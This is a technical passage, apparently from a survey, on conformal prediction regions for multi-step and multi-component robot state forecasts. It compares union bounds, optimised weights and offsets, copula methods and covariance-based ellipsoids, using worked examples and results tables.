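Computing this minimum is awkward because the objective contains both the maximum and the quantile. Encoding the maximum exactly requires a binary variable for every trajectory and step, but Cleaveland and colleagues prove that dropping these variables leaves the optimal value unchanged. They replace the quantile with the optimality conditions of a linear program that computes it. The result is a linear complementarity program, whose constraints are all linear except for some that require the product of two variables to be zero.

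They compared the method with the union bound at α = 5%, averaging over 100 random splits of the data. For simulated pedestrians predicted 20 steps ahead, coverage of whole trajectories was 95.58% with optimised weights and 99.45% with the union bound. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet over 25 steps, coverage was 95.3% and 99.3% respectively. The optimised weights gave smaller regions in both cases. In one pedestrian run, the weights fell from 0.211 at the first step to 0.0118 at the last, so the radius grew 18-fold.

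The improvement was larger for the pedestrians, whose errors had heavier tails. With 20 steps, the union bound uses the 99.75% quantile of the error at each step, which is far above the 95% quantile when the tails are heavy.

Fitting the weights uses trajectories that could otherwise set the threshold. In the F-16 test, using 400 of the 1,000 trajectories for the weights instead of 100 made the regions slightly narrower but raised the standard deviation of coverage across splits from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

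Because the weights add up to one, the threshold q equals 1/(1/ρ₁ + … + 1/ρ_T), where ρ_t is the radius at step t. This is the harmonic mean of the radii divided by T, so it depends mostly on the smallest radii. The program therefore selects radii of 1 m and 10 m over radii of 1.1 m and 8 m, although the second pair would probably be better for planning.

Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, minimise the ordinary average of the radii. Their score subtracts an offset at each step instead of multiplying by a weight:

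s = max(e₁ − r₁, …, e_T − r_T).

The radius at step t is r_t + q. An optimiser uses a separate set of n₁ trajectories to find the offsets r_t with the smallest sum that keep at least ⌈(n₁ + 1)(1 − α)⌉ of those trajectories within r_t at every step. The problem has one yes-or-no variable per trajectory, and the optimiser can fix many of these in advance. For example, it can discard a trajectory whose error at every step exceeds the radius in a solution it has already found. Pang and Margellos prove that no other balls containing as many of these trajectories have a smaller average radius. This result applies only to the trajectories used for fitting. The threshold q, computed from the remaining trajectories, ensures coverage on new data.

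They compared the scores on two simulations of interacting particles with different noise levels, a simulated drone, and daily Covid-19 cases in regions of the UK. The union bound method in their comparison is CF-RNN, which Stankeviciute, Alaa and van der Schaar published in 2021. The table gives the results for a target coverage of 90%, with coverage first and then the total size of the regions over all steps.

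| Data | Steps | Union bound | Optimised weights | Optimised offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, low noise | 25 | 98.3%, 2.04 | 90.1%, 0.81 | 90.5%, 0.69 |
| Particles, high noise | 25 | 95.0%, 6.08 | 90.5%, 5.07 | 90.6%, 4.43 |
| Drone | 10 | 100%, 14.27 | 89.9%, 9.20 | 90.2%, 8.59 |
| Covid-19 cases | 50 | 92.8%, 165.4 | 91.4%, 160.9 | 91.4%, 133.4 |

The offsets gave regions 14% to 17% smaller than the weights did, averaged over ten targets from 50% to 95%. For the drone at the 90% target, the reduction was only 7%, less than the spread between runs. The comparison on the particle data is also biased towards the offsets, because Pang and Margellos fitted them on half of the calibration trajectories but the weights on only a tenth, as a larger share made the program for the weights too slow to solve. The drone and Covid-19 comparisons used equal shares and showed average gains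 of similar size.

The union-bound column shows that this method needs many calibration trajectories. With 500 calibration trajectories and 25 steps, the rank rule selects the second-largest error at each step for a target of 90% and the largest for 95%. On the low-noise particle data, raising the target from 90% to 95% doubled the total area, from 2.04 to 4.12. The Covid-19 data had only 160 calibration trajectories for 50 steps, while a finite bound at 90% requires 499. The reported coverage, 92.8%, and the length were the same for targets of 85%, 90% and 95%, presumably because the software substituted the largest available error for infinity. The coverage was therefore below the 95% target.

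The offsets were also much faster to compute. On the high-noise particle data at 90% confidence, optimising the offsets took 0.12 seconds, while optimising the weights took more than 9,000. Cleaveland and colleagues had reported 0.2 seconds for the weights on a problem of similar size, with 50 trajectories and 20 steps, but at 95% confidence. The confidence level may explain much of the difference. At 95%, the program leaves out two of the 50 trajectories, and there are 1,225 ways to choose them. At 90% it leaves out five, and there are about 2.1 million ways.

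Both methods could also set the proportions of a box for a single step, with state components in place of time steps. The proportions would depend on the units, as with an unscaled norm, unless the engineer first divides the errors by fixed scales. With offsets, the threshold would add the same number to every bound, whatever its unit. Minimising the box's volume instead would avoid this dependence, because a change of units multiplies the volume of every candidate box by the same factor.

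If the safety requirement is known in advance, the engineer does not need bounds on individual states. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) expresses requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on trajectories. The logic assigns each trajectory a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the requirement and larger if it does so by a wider margin. The paper's direct method uses the predicted number minus the true one as the score. A single threshold is then enough for any number of components and steps, and prediction errors that are irrelevant to the requirement do not affect the score. However, a new requirement needs a new calibration, while a box around each predicted state can be used for any requirement on those states.

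## Using copulas to share the error budget between components

The Bonferroni correction makes no use of how often large errors in different components occur together. A copula measures exactly this. The first step is to replace each error by its level, the share of transitions with an error no larger in the same component. A velocity error at level 0.95 is at least as large as 95% of all velocity errors, whatever the unit. The copula C then gives the probability that all the levels stay below chosen limits at once:

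C(u₁, …, u_d) = P(level of component 1 ≤ u₁, …, level of component d ≤ u_d).

In 1959 Abe Sklar proved that every joint distribution can be expressed as the distribution of each component and a copula that links them. If the component distributions are continuous, the copula is unique. An engineer can therefore estimate the size of the errors in each component first and their dependence afterwards.

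With two components, C(0.95, 0.95) is the probability that both errors lie below their own 95% quantiles. It ranges from 90%, if the errors never exceed their quantiles together, to 95%, if each exceeds its quantile only when the other does. The last column of the table shows the common level that both components need for 90% joint coverage.

| Dependence between the two errors | Both below their 95% quantiles | Level needed for 90% |
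|---|---|---|
| large errors never coincide | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| independent | 90.25% | 94.9% |
| the cart | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| large errors always coincide | 95.0% | 90.0% |

The first row is the Bonferroni correction and the second the Šidák correction.

### From levels to a box

Messoudi and colleagues turn this into a prediction region as follows.

1. Compute the absolute error of every calibration transition in every component.
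2. Convert each error to its level within the calibration set.
3. For a trial level u, estimate C(u, …, u). The simplest estimate is the share of calibration transitions in which no component's level exceeds u.
4. Find the smallest u for which this estimate is at least 1 − α. Bisection works, because the estimate never falls as u rises.
5. Let the bound for each component be the u-quantile of its own errors.

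Of 1,000 cart transitions, about 65 exceed the position bound at level 0.935 and about 65 exceed the velocity bound. About 30 of these exceed both, so about 100 transitions fall outside the box.

The resulting box allows errors of up to 0.037 m and 0.369 m/s, the same as the box from the scaled maximum. The two boxes match because the cart's two absolute errors have the same distribution apart from their scale, so equal levels correspond to equal multiples of the standard deviation. A copula with equal levels can improve on that box only if the distributions differ in shape. With the jolts described earlier, which occur in 12% of transitions and affect only velocity, the copula gives bounds of 0.039 m and 2.57 m/s, while the scaled maximum with the old scales gives 0.217 m and 2.17 m/s. Well-chosen scales would fix the scaled maximum, but the copula doesn't require choosing any.

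### Four ways to estimate the dependence

Assuming independence requires no estimate, since C is then the product of the levels. The Gumbel copula adds one parameter, θ, which the engineer fits to the calibration errors. At equal levels it has a simple form:

C(u, …, u) = u^(d^(1/θ)).

With θ = 1 the errors are independent, and as θ grows, large errors coincide more often. For the cart, θ ≈ 1.54 gives the right box at α = 10%. With the same θ at α = 1%, about 1.08% of transitions would fall outside the box, because extreme Gaussian errors coincide less often than a Gumbel copula implies. The Gumbel family also gives every pair of components the same dependence, and it cannot represent large errors that coincide less often than independent ones would, such as those of the walking robot whose feet land at different times.

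The empirical copula, the plain count in step 3, assumes no particular form of dependence but needs more data. Messoudi and colleagues compared it with the other two on the eight data sets of their Šidák test, none of which concerns robot dynamics. They used ten-fold cross-validation and set aside a tenth of the training examples for calibration. The table shows six of the data sets. Excess coverage is in percentage points, averaged over a range of confidence levels. Volumes are medians at α = 10%, relative to the box that assumes independence.

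| Data set | Targets | Excess, independence | Excess, Gumbel | Excess, empirical | Volume, Gumbel | Volume, empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor positioning | 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 56% | 51% |
| Civic complaints | 3 | 9.0 | 2.7 | −1.4 | 60% | 47% |
| River flow (rf1) | 8 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 47% | 31% |
| River flow (rf2) | 8 | 6.1 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 29% | 27% |
| Supply chain (scm1d) | 16 | 14.4 | 10.3 | −0.7 | 37% | 3.3% |
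| Supply chain (scm20d) | 16 | 16.8 | 10.2 | −1.3 | 3.3% | 0.8% |

Volume exaggerates the reductions for 16 targets, because a region with 130 times less volume in 16 dimensions has sides only about 26% shorter on average. The Gumbel copula's excess of ten points for 16 targets suggests that one parameter cannot describe the dependence among 16 errors.

The empirical copula came closest to the requested coverage but often fell slightly below it. The shortfall was largest for the civic complaints, which had only about 100 calibration examples. On the largest data set, which has 241,600 examples of a computation's running time, coverage was on target and the boxes had 19% of the volume of those that assumed independence. On a small data set about the origin of music, the empirical copula's boxes were 47% larger than those that assumed independence. That data set has two targets that seem nearly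 independent, and fewer than 100 calibration examples for estimating their dependence.

A vine copula, which lies between a one-parameter copula and a plain count, builds the joint dependence from copulas for two variables at a time. For the errors of a robot's hip, knee and ankle, one copula could link hip and knee, a second knee and ankle, and a third hip and ankle given the knee error. A vine for d components has d(d − 1)/2 such copulas, or 136 for 17 components. They form a sequence of layers called trees, and *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Non-Parametric Copulas* (2013) proposes pruning the model by assuming independence in the last of them. Keeping only the first tree would reduce the 136 copulas to 16.

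Park and Cho (2025), in *Semiparametric conformal prediction*, estimate the joint distribution of the scores with nonparametric vines. They then correct the estimated quantile with its influence function, which describes how much each observation moves the estimate. The method scales to many targets and handles calibration data with missing labels. Its coverage is exact only in the limit of infinitely many calibration examples.

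### A second calibration set

The shortfalls in the table are partly systematic. With equal levels, the count in step 3 is almost the same procedure as max-rank. Both take their levels from the calibration set, so they fail in the same way when there are many components and few transitions. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) makes the more general point that these copula methods define no nonconformity score in the sense of split conformal prediction. The empirical copula is valid only as n goes to infinity, and a parametric copula also requires the errors to follow the assumed family.

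*Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) presents CopulaCPTS, a method that splits the calibration data into two sets. It estimates the distribution of each error on the first set, then converts the errors in the second set to levels and estimates the copula from those levels. It also adds one imaginary case with infinite errors to the second set to represent the unknown new case.

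The copula in CopulaCPTS joins time steps, not state components. At each step, the component errors are combined into a Euclidean distance, so the region is a sequence of balls, one per step. The same algorithm works for a single step if state components take the place of time steps.

The tests covered simulated particles and drones, Covid-19 cases in the UK, and vehicle paths from Argoverse, a data set for automated driving. Each entry gives coverage at a 90% target, followed by the average region size. CF-RNN again stands for the union bound, and "one set" is the copula method without the split.

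| Data | Steps | CF-RNN | Copula, one set | CopulaCPTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, low noise | 25 | 97.3%, 1.97 | 86.9%, 0.63 | 91.3%, 1.08 |
| Particles, high noise | 25 | 94.5%, 5.80 | 88.6%, 4.67 | 90.6%, 5.27 |
| Drone | 10 | 91.6%, 32.2 | 89.2%, 16.9 | 90.0%, 17.1 |
| Covid-19 cases | 50 | 95.4%, 610 | 90.8%, 414 | 90.5%, 409 |
| Argoverse | 30 | 98.8%, 397 | 89.7%, 107 | 90.2%, 127 |

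CopulaCPTS reached the target everywhere, and its regions were smaller than those of the union bound, though the size of the reduction is less certain. For the low-noise particles, the appendix attributes the area of 1.97 to a different forecasting network and gives 1.20 for CF-RNN itself, which would reduce the gain from 45% to 10%.

The explanation above only partly accounts for the one-set column. The simulations had 2,250 calibration trajectories, so reusing them for 25 steps should lower coverage by at most about one percentage point, but it fell by three. The loss should have been greatest on the Covid-19 data, which had only 100 trajectories for 50 steps, yet coverage there was 90.8%. With so few runs, much of the difference may be noise.

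The dependence between steps can also change as a planner feeds each prediction back into the model. Sun and Yu forecast 14 days of Covid-19 cases with a model that predicts seven days at a time. Reusing the copula from the first seven days gave 88.2% coverage, while re-estimating it for each forecast gave 90.1%.

### Why equal levels keep the guarantee

Many combinations of component levels give the same joint coverage. CopulaCPTS uses gradient descent to search for the one with the smallest sum, and Sun and Yu state that any combination that reaches 1 − α coverage on the second set is valid. Their proof ranks the new vector of levels among the old ones, but these vectors have only a partial order. If one transition has the larger position error and another has the larger velocity error, neither ranks above the other.

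This matters in a small example with two independent errors, a first set so large that the levels are exact, nine transitions in the second set, and α = 20%. The box must contain eight of the nine transitions. The search leaves out whichever one allows the largest reduction in a bound, and so adapts the box to these nine. Averaged over many draws, such boxes have a coverage of about 67%, while boxes with equal levels have exactly the intended 80%.

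The loss shrinks as the second set grows. If large errors rarely coincide and the engineer fixes in advance how the components share the misses, the loss is about (d − 1)/(n + 1). In the particle tests, with d = 25 steps and n = 1,125 trajectories in the second set, that is about two percentage points. The loss is larger with the search, because it picks the shares that happen to suit the second set best. The table shows no such loss, perhaps because errors at successive steps tend to coincide and the gradient search only approximates the optimum.

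Using the same level for every component avoids the problem because it reduces the vector to a single number, the largest level of any component. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025) uses this number as the score. It computes the levels from separate tuning data, which restores the guarantee that max-rank lacks.

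Equal levels are optimal when the goal is to minimize the largest component coverage level. If a combination of levels gives enough joint coverage, raising them all to the largest cannot reduce that coverage and leaves the largest level unchanged, so no unequal combination can do better. The search over d levels therefore reduces to a search over one.

Wen and colleagues tested four methods on synthetic data with three targets and 10,000 calibration samples. All four had almost exactly the requested coverage when the errors were independent. When the errors were correlated, the method that assumes independence covered too much, while the other three, including CopulaCPTS, still had close to the requested coverage. With samples this large, a flaw in the choice of levels would reduce coverage only slightly.

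A third repair keeps the fitted copula and corrects its result. *Hierarchical Copula-based Conformal Prediction and Exact Validity via Nested Prediction Regions* (Mukama, Messoudi and colleagues, 2025) starts from nested copula-based regions, where the region at a higher confidence level always contains the region at a lower one. The confidence level of the smallest region containing a transition is then a single number, which a further conformal calibration step can correct for errors in the copula.

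### How much data more components need

Equal levels also keep the data requirement manageable, because the copula only has to be estimated along its diagonal, where all the levels are the same. The diagonal is a function of one variable for any number of components d. Allowing the levels to differ requires estimating the copula over the whole d-dimensional cube.

The number of components still affects how much tuning data is needed. An error larger than every tuning error in its component has level 1, the highest possible. If more than a share α of transitions contain such an error, the threshold is likely to be 1 as well, and the box becomes infinite. For d components with independent errors and n₁ tuning transitions, this share is about d/(n₁ + 1), so n₁ must be at least about d/α. With 17 components and α = 5%, that is about 340 tuning transitions, as many as Bonferroni needs for calibration.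 Setting the threshold takes at least 19 more transitions.

Dependence between the errors lowers this number. In the Covid-19 test, each half of the calibration data contained 50 trajectories of 50 daily steps. If errors on different days were independent, 63% of new trajectories would have a larger error on at least one day than any of the 50 calibration trajectories had on that day, so no finite region of this kind could reach 90% coverage. The regions did reach 90% on average, which shows that the daily errors are closely linked. But one of three runs fell below the target, and Sun and Yu recommend the method only where calibration data are abundant.

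### Giving some components tighter bounds

Equal levels treat every component as equally important. *Conformal Multi-Target Hyperrectangles* (2024) explicitly aims for this, on the grounds that coverage matters as much in one dimension as in another. For a shield, some components often matter more than others, as position matters more than speed when the cart runs close to a wall but far below the speed limit.

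The engineer can express such a preference without losing the guarantee by fixing the ratio of the misses in advance. Let p_j be the share of tuning errors in component j that are at least as large as the new one, counting the new one itself so that p_j is never zero. The score is then

s = max(w₁/p₁, …, w_d/p_d),

and a component with three times the weight of another may exceed its bound about three times as often. If position has weight 3 and velocity weight 1, the cart's errors exceed their bounds in about 9% and 3% of transitions. The bounds are 0.034 m and 0.43 m/s. Bonferroni shares of 9% and 1% gave the same position bound but a velocity bound of 0.515 m/s.

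The box cannot contain the next state more often than the position bound holds, so the position bound must hold in at least 90% of transitions. The bound therefore cannot be smaller than 0.033 m, even with no bound on velocity. Equal levels give 0.037 m, so unequal levels can reduce it by at most 0.004 m.

More components give more room to redistribute the error budget. For 17 independent Gaussian errors and α = 10%, equal levels put every bound at 2.74 standard deviations. Allowing one component to miss 5% of the time reduces its bound by 28%, to 1.96, while the other 16 bounds grow by only 7%, to 2.93.

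Without such a preference, unequal levels seem to help little. Sun and Yu compared equal levels with the levels their search chose. The chosen levels made the average region 14% smaller on the Covid-19 data but 8% larger on Argoverse, and Sun and Yu saw no significant difference overall. One reason may be that the search minimises the sum of the levels, not the size of the region. When a component has heavy tails, raising its level slightly can make the region's side along that component much longer.

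The box stays parallel to the axes whatever levels are chosen. The levels come from absolute errors, so the cart's box would be the same if the correlation between its position and velocity errors were −0.8. The box includes a corner where the cart is 0.037 m ahead of its prediction and 0.369 m/s slower, although the two errors almost never combine in this way. Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues (2025) left copula methods out of their comparison in *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification for 2D/3D Anatomical Landmark Localization Using Multi-output Conformal Prediction*, partly because boxes parallel to the axes can fit errors in spatial coordinates poorly, and partly because the methods need extra data for a second calibration set.

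## Ellipsoidal regions from the covariance of the errors

The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, avoids the box's wasted corners because it keeps the signs of the errors and takes into account how they vary together. For a residual r and an estimated covariance matrix Σ̂, the score is

s = √(rᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ r).

The engineer estimates Σ̂ once, from transitions outside the training and calibration sets, and uses the same matrix for every state and action.

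Any covariance matrix can be factored as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal, and the score is the Euclidean length of the vector u = L⁻¹r. For the cart, this vector is

u₁ = r₁ / 0.02, u₂ = (r₂ − 8r₁) / 0.12,

with the position error r₁ in metres and the velocity error r₂ in metres per second. The first entry is the position error in standard deviations. A position error of r₁ comes with an average velocity error of 8r₁, and the second entry measures what remains after subtracting this, again in standard deviations.

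The residual of 0.03 m and 0.12 m/s now scores 1.80 and the residual of 0.01 m and 0.30 m/s scores 1.90, so the second is slightly worse. Changing the unit of a component changes Σ̂ to match, so the scores stay the same. A cart that ends up 0.037 m ahead of its prediction and 0.369 m/s too fast scores 1.9, but a cart that is equally far ahead and 0.369 m/s too slow scores 5.8.

In terms of u, the prediction region is a ball of radius q. Converting u back to r turns the ball into an ellipsoid and multiplies its volume by the determinant of L, which is √det Σ̂. The volume is therefore

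V = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · q^d · √det Σ̂.

For the cart, √det Σ̂ is 0.0024 and q is 2.146, so the area is π × 4.605 × 0.0024 ≈ 0.0347 m·m/s. This is about a tenth of the original disc's area.

| Region with 90% coverage | Area (m·m/s) | Position bound | Velocity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc (identity matrix) | 0.343 | 0.330 m | 0.330 m/s |
| Ellipse from standard deviations only (diagonal matrix) | 0.064 | 0.045 m | 0.451 m/s |
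| Box from the scaled maximum | 0.0545 | 0.037 m | 0.369 m/s |
| Ellipse from the full covariance | 0.0347 | 0.043 m | 0.429 m/s |

The full ellipse has the smallest area, but it extends further than the box in both position and velocity, which matters for a shield's margin.

An ellipsoid can save volume even when the errors are uncorrelated. For independent Gaussian errors of equal variance, the cube is only 5% larger than the ball in two dimensions, but in 17 dimensions it has about 36 times the volume, though shortening each side of the cube by 19% would remove that difference. Correlation adds to the saving. In the cart's case, it multiplies the ellipse's area by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

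### The threshold in place of the chi-square quantile

Statisticians used such ellipsoids long before conformal prediction. If the errors are Gaussian with known covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, and a quantile of that distribution sets the size of the classical region. For d = 2 and 90% coverage, the quantile is 4.605, which corresponds to a Mahalanobis distance of 2.146. Conformal prediction keeps the shape but uses the conformal threshold to set the size, so the coverage guarantee does not require Gaussian errors.

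The difference matters most at high coverage. Suppose the cart's errors keep their covariance but follow a heavy-tailed t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The classical 90% ellipse then covers 92.5% of transitions, so it is a little too large. The classical 99% ellipse covers only 96.9%, so it misses about three times as often as intended. The conformal threshold corrects both. At 99%, it raises the squared radius from 9.2 to about 20.5.

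In *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, Johnstone and Cox (2021) compared the two ways of setting the size. Robust optimisation chooses the decision with the best worst-case outcome over a set of possible values, called the uncertainty set. In their simulations, the decision was how to divide one unit among two or ten options with random costs. The costs followed normal or t-distributions, and the methods learned from 100 to 2,500 past observations. Johnstone and Cox repeated each experiment 100 times.

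The conformal ellipsoids had coverage much closer to the target for both kinds of distribution. But the decisions were no better, since the cost exceeded in a share α of test cases was about the same for both ellipsoids. When the costs were independent, ignoring the uncertainty made this cost lower than with either ellipsoid.

Part of this result follows from the problem itself. The worst cost over an ellipsoid is the average cost of the decision plus q times its standard deviation. If all options have the same average cost, the best decision is the one with the smallest standard deviation, whatever q is, so better calibration could not have helped. It is harder to explain why ignoring uncertainty did better. With two independent normal costs of equal spread, dividing the unit equally lowers the 90% quantile from 1.28 to 0.91 standard deviations above the average, and a robust method should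 find this solution. Johnstone and Cox say the poor performance needs further study. They tested only uncertainty in the objective, whereas a shield has uncertainty in its constraints, where the size of the region directly affects which actions are allowed.

### What can go wrong with the covariance

A covariance matrix for d components has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, which is three for the cart and 153 for 17 components. Errors in these entries make the region larger but do not reduce coverage, because the engineer fixes the matrix before computing the calibration scores. For 17 Gaussian errors at 90% coverage, the ellipsoid has about 14 times the ideal volume if Σ̂ comes from 50 transitions, 1.9 times with 170 and 1.1 times with 1,000. If the engineer used the chi-square quantile as the threshold instead, the region from 50 transitions would be smaller but would contain the next state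 only about half the time. With fewer than 17 transitions, Σ̂ has no inverse and the score is undefined.

The standard remedy for small samples is shrinkage, which replaces Σ̂ with a weighted average of Σ̂ and a simpler matrix, such as the diagonal of Σ̂. This pulls the estimated correlations towards zero, which introduces a small bias but makes the estimate much more stable. In 2004, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula that computes the weight from the data when the simpler matrix is a multiple of the identity.

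A simpler remedy is to add a small constant λ to each diagonal entry. Henderson, Mazoyer and Gamboa (2024) do this in *Adaptive inference with random ellipsoids through Conformal Conditional Linear Expectation*, partly for numerical stability. However, the constant makes the region depend on the units again. With position in metres, λ = 0.001 more than triples the cart's position variance and increases the area of the ellipse from 0.035 to 0.060 m·m/s. With position in centimetres, the same λ has almost no effect. Standardising the components first avoids this, as does shrinking Σ̂ towards its diagonal.

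Outliers distort the covariance far more than they distort the threshold. Suppose a sensor fault adds velocity errors of 5 m/s, in either direction, to 1% of the cart's transitions. If Σ̂ is estimated from clean data and only the calibration set contains faults, the region's area grows by about 4%, because the threshold depends on the rank of the scores, not their size. If the data used to estimate Σ̂ also contain faults, the estimated velocity variance rises sevenfold, the estimated correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and the area grows to 2.7 times its original value.

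Robust estimates limit this damage. The minimum covariance determinant, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in the 1980s, uses only a fixed share of the transitions, for example three quarters, chosen so that the covariance matrix of their errors has the smallest determinant. Such estimates are too small and normally need a correction factor, but here the threshold sets the scale. However, the discarded errors may be real. If a walking robot's largest errors all occur when a foot strikes the ground, a robust estimate will not reflect their shape.

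When the errors have heavy tails, a few large ones dominate Σ̂ even if no sensor is faulty, and Σ̂ varies widely from sample to sample. For some distributions the true covariance is infinite. An ellipsoid can still be the right shape, because only the relative sizes of the matrix's entries matter, not their overall scale. Henderson and colleagues found in simulations that their ellipsoids may still converge for heavy-tailed data, although their proof requires a finite covariance.

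Whether the ellipsoid is smaller than the ball depends on the error distribution. Henderson and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the ellipsoid is never larger than the ball if the distribution is elliptical and its density falls from the centre outwards. Elliptical distributions, such as Gaussian and multivariate t-distributions, have constant density on ellipsoids of one common shape. Henderson and colleagues also construct a counterexample from independent components whose tails decay at different rates. One component has a small variance but a long tail, which is stretched when the component is rescaled to unit variance. The ball is then smaller than the ellipsoid for small enough α.

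Skewed errors waste volume in a different way, because an ellipsoid is symmetric about its centre. Suppose a model ignores friction, so its error in one component always has the same sign, and suppose this error follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. At 90% coverage, an interval centred on the prediction has length 4.61, and errors never fall in half of it. Shifting its centre by the average error reduces the length to 2.61. The shortest possible interval has a different centre and length 2.30. Estimating the average error on separate data therefore removes most of the excess length in this case.

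### Redundant components and few sources of noise

Even with unlimited data, the covariance matrix can be singular and so have no inverse. One cause is a state with redundant components, such as the positions of two carts together with the gap between them. Another is noise that enters through fewer channels than the state has components. If a constant unmodelled push during a step of 0.2 s is the only source of error, the cart's position error is always 0.1 s times its velocity error. All residuals then lie on one line, and the ellipse shrinks to a line segment.

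In practice, Σ̂ is usually only nearly singular, because sensors and rounding add a little noise. The score then gives very large weight to the direction in which the errors hardly vary. A deviation of a fraction of a millimetre in that direction can set off an alarm, and if such deviations are more common in the calibration data than in the data used to estimate Σ̂, they determine the threshold for the whole region.

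The pseudo-inverse, which Principato and colleagues use, inverts the matrix only in the directions in which the errors vary. Errors in the remaining directions get no weight, however large they are. This is harmless if such errors are impossible, as when the gap always equals the difference of the two positions in both the prediction and the observation. It is risky for the push, because if a wheel slips, the cart's errors leave the line and the score ignores their perpendicular component. Adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, about as large as the variance of the sensor noise, makes the score count such errors without letting them dominate.

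A neural network may predict a gap that contradicts its predicted positions, although the two always agree in the true state. Principato and colleagues correct this for hierarchical data, in which some components are sums of others, such as national and regional electricity use. They move the prediction to the nearest consistent point, using the score to measure distance. The true state is also consistent, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared score of the original prediction equals the squared score of the corrected one plus the squared size of the correction. Every calibration score therefore stays the same or falls, and so does the threshold. The matrix is unchanged, so the ellipsoid cannot become larger. This result holds without any assumption about the errors.

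Some of the reduction in size may come from excluding states that cannot occur. If the correction always has the same size, the old and new ellipsoids cover equally large regions of the consistent states. A shield that checks only consistent states would then gain only a better-placed centre.

### One data set for the covariance and the threshold

Estimating Σ̂ on separate transitions leaves fewer for calibration, but estimating it on the calibration set lowers coverage. Each calibration residual contributes to Σ̂ and so lowers its own score, while the new residual does not. With 17-dimensional Gaussian errors and 200 transitions used for both estimation and calibration, coverage would be about 82% instead of 90%. Johnstone and Cox report Arun Kuchibhotla's recommendation to estimate the covariance on the half of the data used for training, but the formula for their final uncertainty set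 uses the calibration half.

Full conformal prediction avoids this imbalance. For each candidate next state, it adds the candidate to the data, refits the model, and recomputes the covariance matrix and all the scores. The candidate belongs to the region if its score is not too large compared with the rest. The region need not be an ellipsoid, because the matrix and the threshold change from one candidate to the next. Johnstone and Cox show an example with a dented boundary. Such a region can complicate optimisation, so they used the split version for their uncertainty sets.

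Henderson and colleagues found a compromise that does give an ellipsoid. They keep the model fixed but include the candidate's residual in the covariance matrix, so all n + 1 residuals influence the matrix in the same way. The n old scores then depend on the candidate, so the method replaces each with an upper bound that holds for every candidate. This makes the region slightly larger than necessary but preserves the guarantee.

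In the simplest version, let Q be the order statistic of the squared distances when the calibration set serves both purposes. The squared radius of the ellipsoid is then

ρ = (Q + 1) / (1 − (Q + 1)/n) − 1.

In the example with 17 error components and 200 transitions, Q is about 24.4 and ρ is about 28.1, so the formula compensates for using the data twice. The ellipsoid is centred at the prediction plus the average residual, which also corrects any constant bias in the model. The region is certain to be finite if α is at least (d + 1)/(n + 1). For 17 components and α = 10%, this requires at least 179 transitions in total.

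### Fitting the smallest region directly

The covariance describes the average spread of the errors, but the size of the region depends on the errors near its boundary. Braun and colleagues therefore choose the matrix by the volume it produces. If the score is the length of Λr for some matrix Λ, the logarithm of the region's volume is, apart from a constant,

d · log q − log det Λ,

where q is the order statistic of the scores for that Λ. The Mahalanobis score is the special case in which Λ is the inverse square root of Σ̂. Braun and colleagues search over all such matrices for the one that minimises this expression on the training data, and then compute the final threshold on a separate calibration set.

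Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for large problems, because it requires deciding which points to leave outside the region. One of their algorithms rewrites the objective as the difference of two convex functions and solves a series of convex problems, which may end in a local minimum. A simpler version replaces the order statistic with an average of the largest scores. It solves only one convex problem, but extreme errors influence it more. On Gaussian data, both algorithms gave nearly the same ellipse, close to the one from the covariance. On exponential data, the simpler version stretched the region towards the tail.

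The order statistic makes the fit insensitive to outliers if their share is below α. In a test with one predicted component, Braun and colleagues replaced a share of 3α/4 of the data with extreme values. Their regions remained stable, but a method based on estimated quantiles failed because it allowed for only α/2 on each side and all the outliers were on one side.

### A covariance that varies with the input

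All the ellipsoids so far have the same shape and size at every state and action. Suppose 10% of the cart's transitions are on ice, where every error is five times as large. A single ellipse that covers 90% of all transitions has an area of 0.062 m·m/s and covers 98% of the transitions on the dry track but 15% of those on ice. Separate ellipses with 90% coverage on each surface have areas of 0.035 m·m/s on the dry track and 0.87 m·m/s on ice, or 0.118 m·m/s averaged over all transitions.

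Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau adapt the ellipsoid to each new input in *Ellipsoidal conformal inference for multi-target regression* (2022). They compute the covariance of the residuals of the nearest inputs in the data and average it with the covariance of all residuals, which stabilises the estimate when there are few neighbours. For a transition model, the choice of neighbours depends on how the engineer measures distance between states and actions, so the units matter again. Henderson and colleagues point out that the method also needs enough data close to each input.

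Braun and colleagues compared a version without the averaging to a single covariance, a box from quantile regression, and their own method. For this comparison, their method used a neural network that outputs a different matrix for each input, and also fitted the norm and refined the predictions. The table gives the d-th root of the volume at 90% coverage, which is the side length of a cube with the same volume.

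| Data | Components | Box | One covariance | Local covariance | Minimum volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, constant | 4 | 6.63 | 5.43 | 5.34 | 5.11 |
| Gaussian noise, varying | 4 | 9.21 | 8.39 | 7.97 | 7.43 |
| Exponential noise, constant | 4 | 7.63 | 6.57 | 6.45 | 6.00 |
| Exponential noise, varying | 4 | 10.66 | 9.46 | 9.40 | 8.45 |
| River flow (rf1) | 8 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
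| Supply chain (scm1d) | 16 | 2.71 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.47 |
| Supply chain (scm20d) | 16 | 3.45 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 1.51 |

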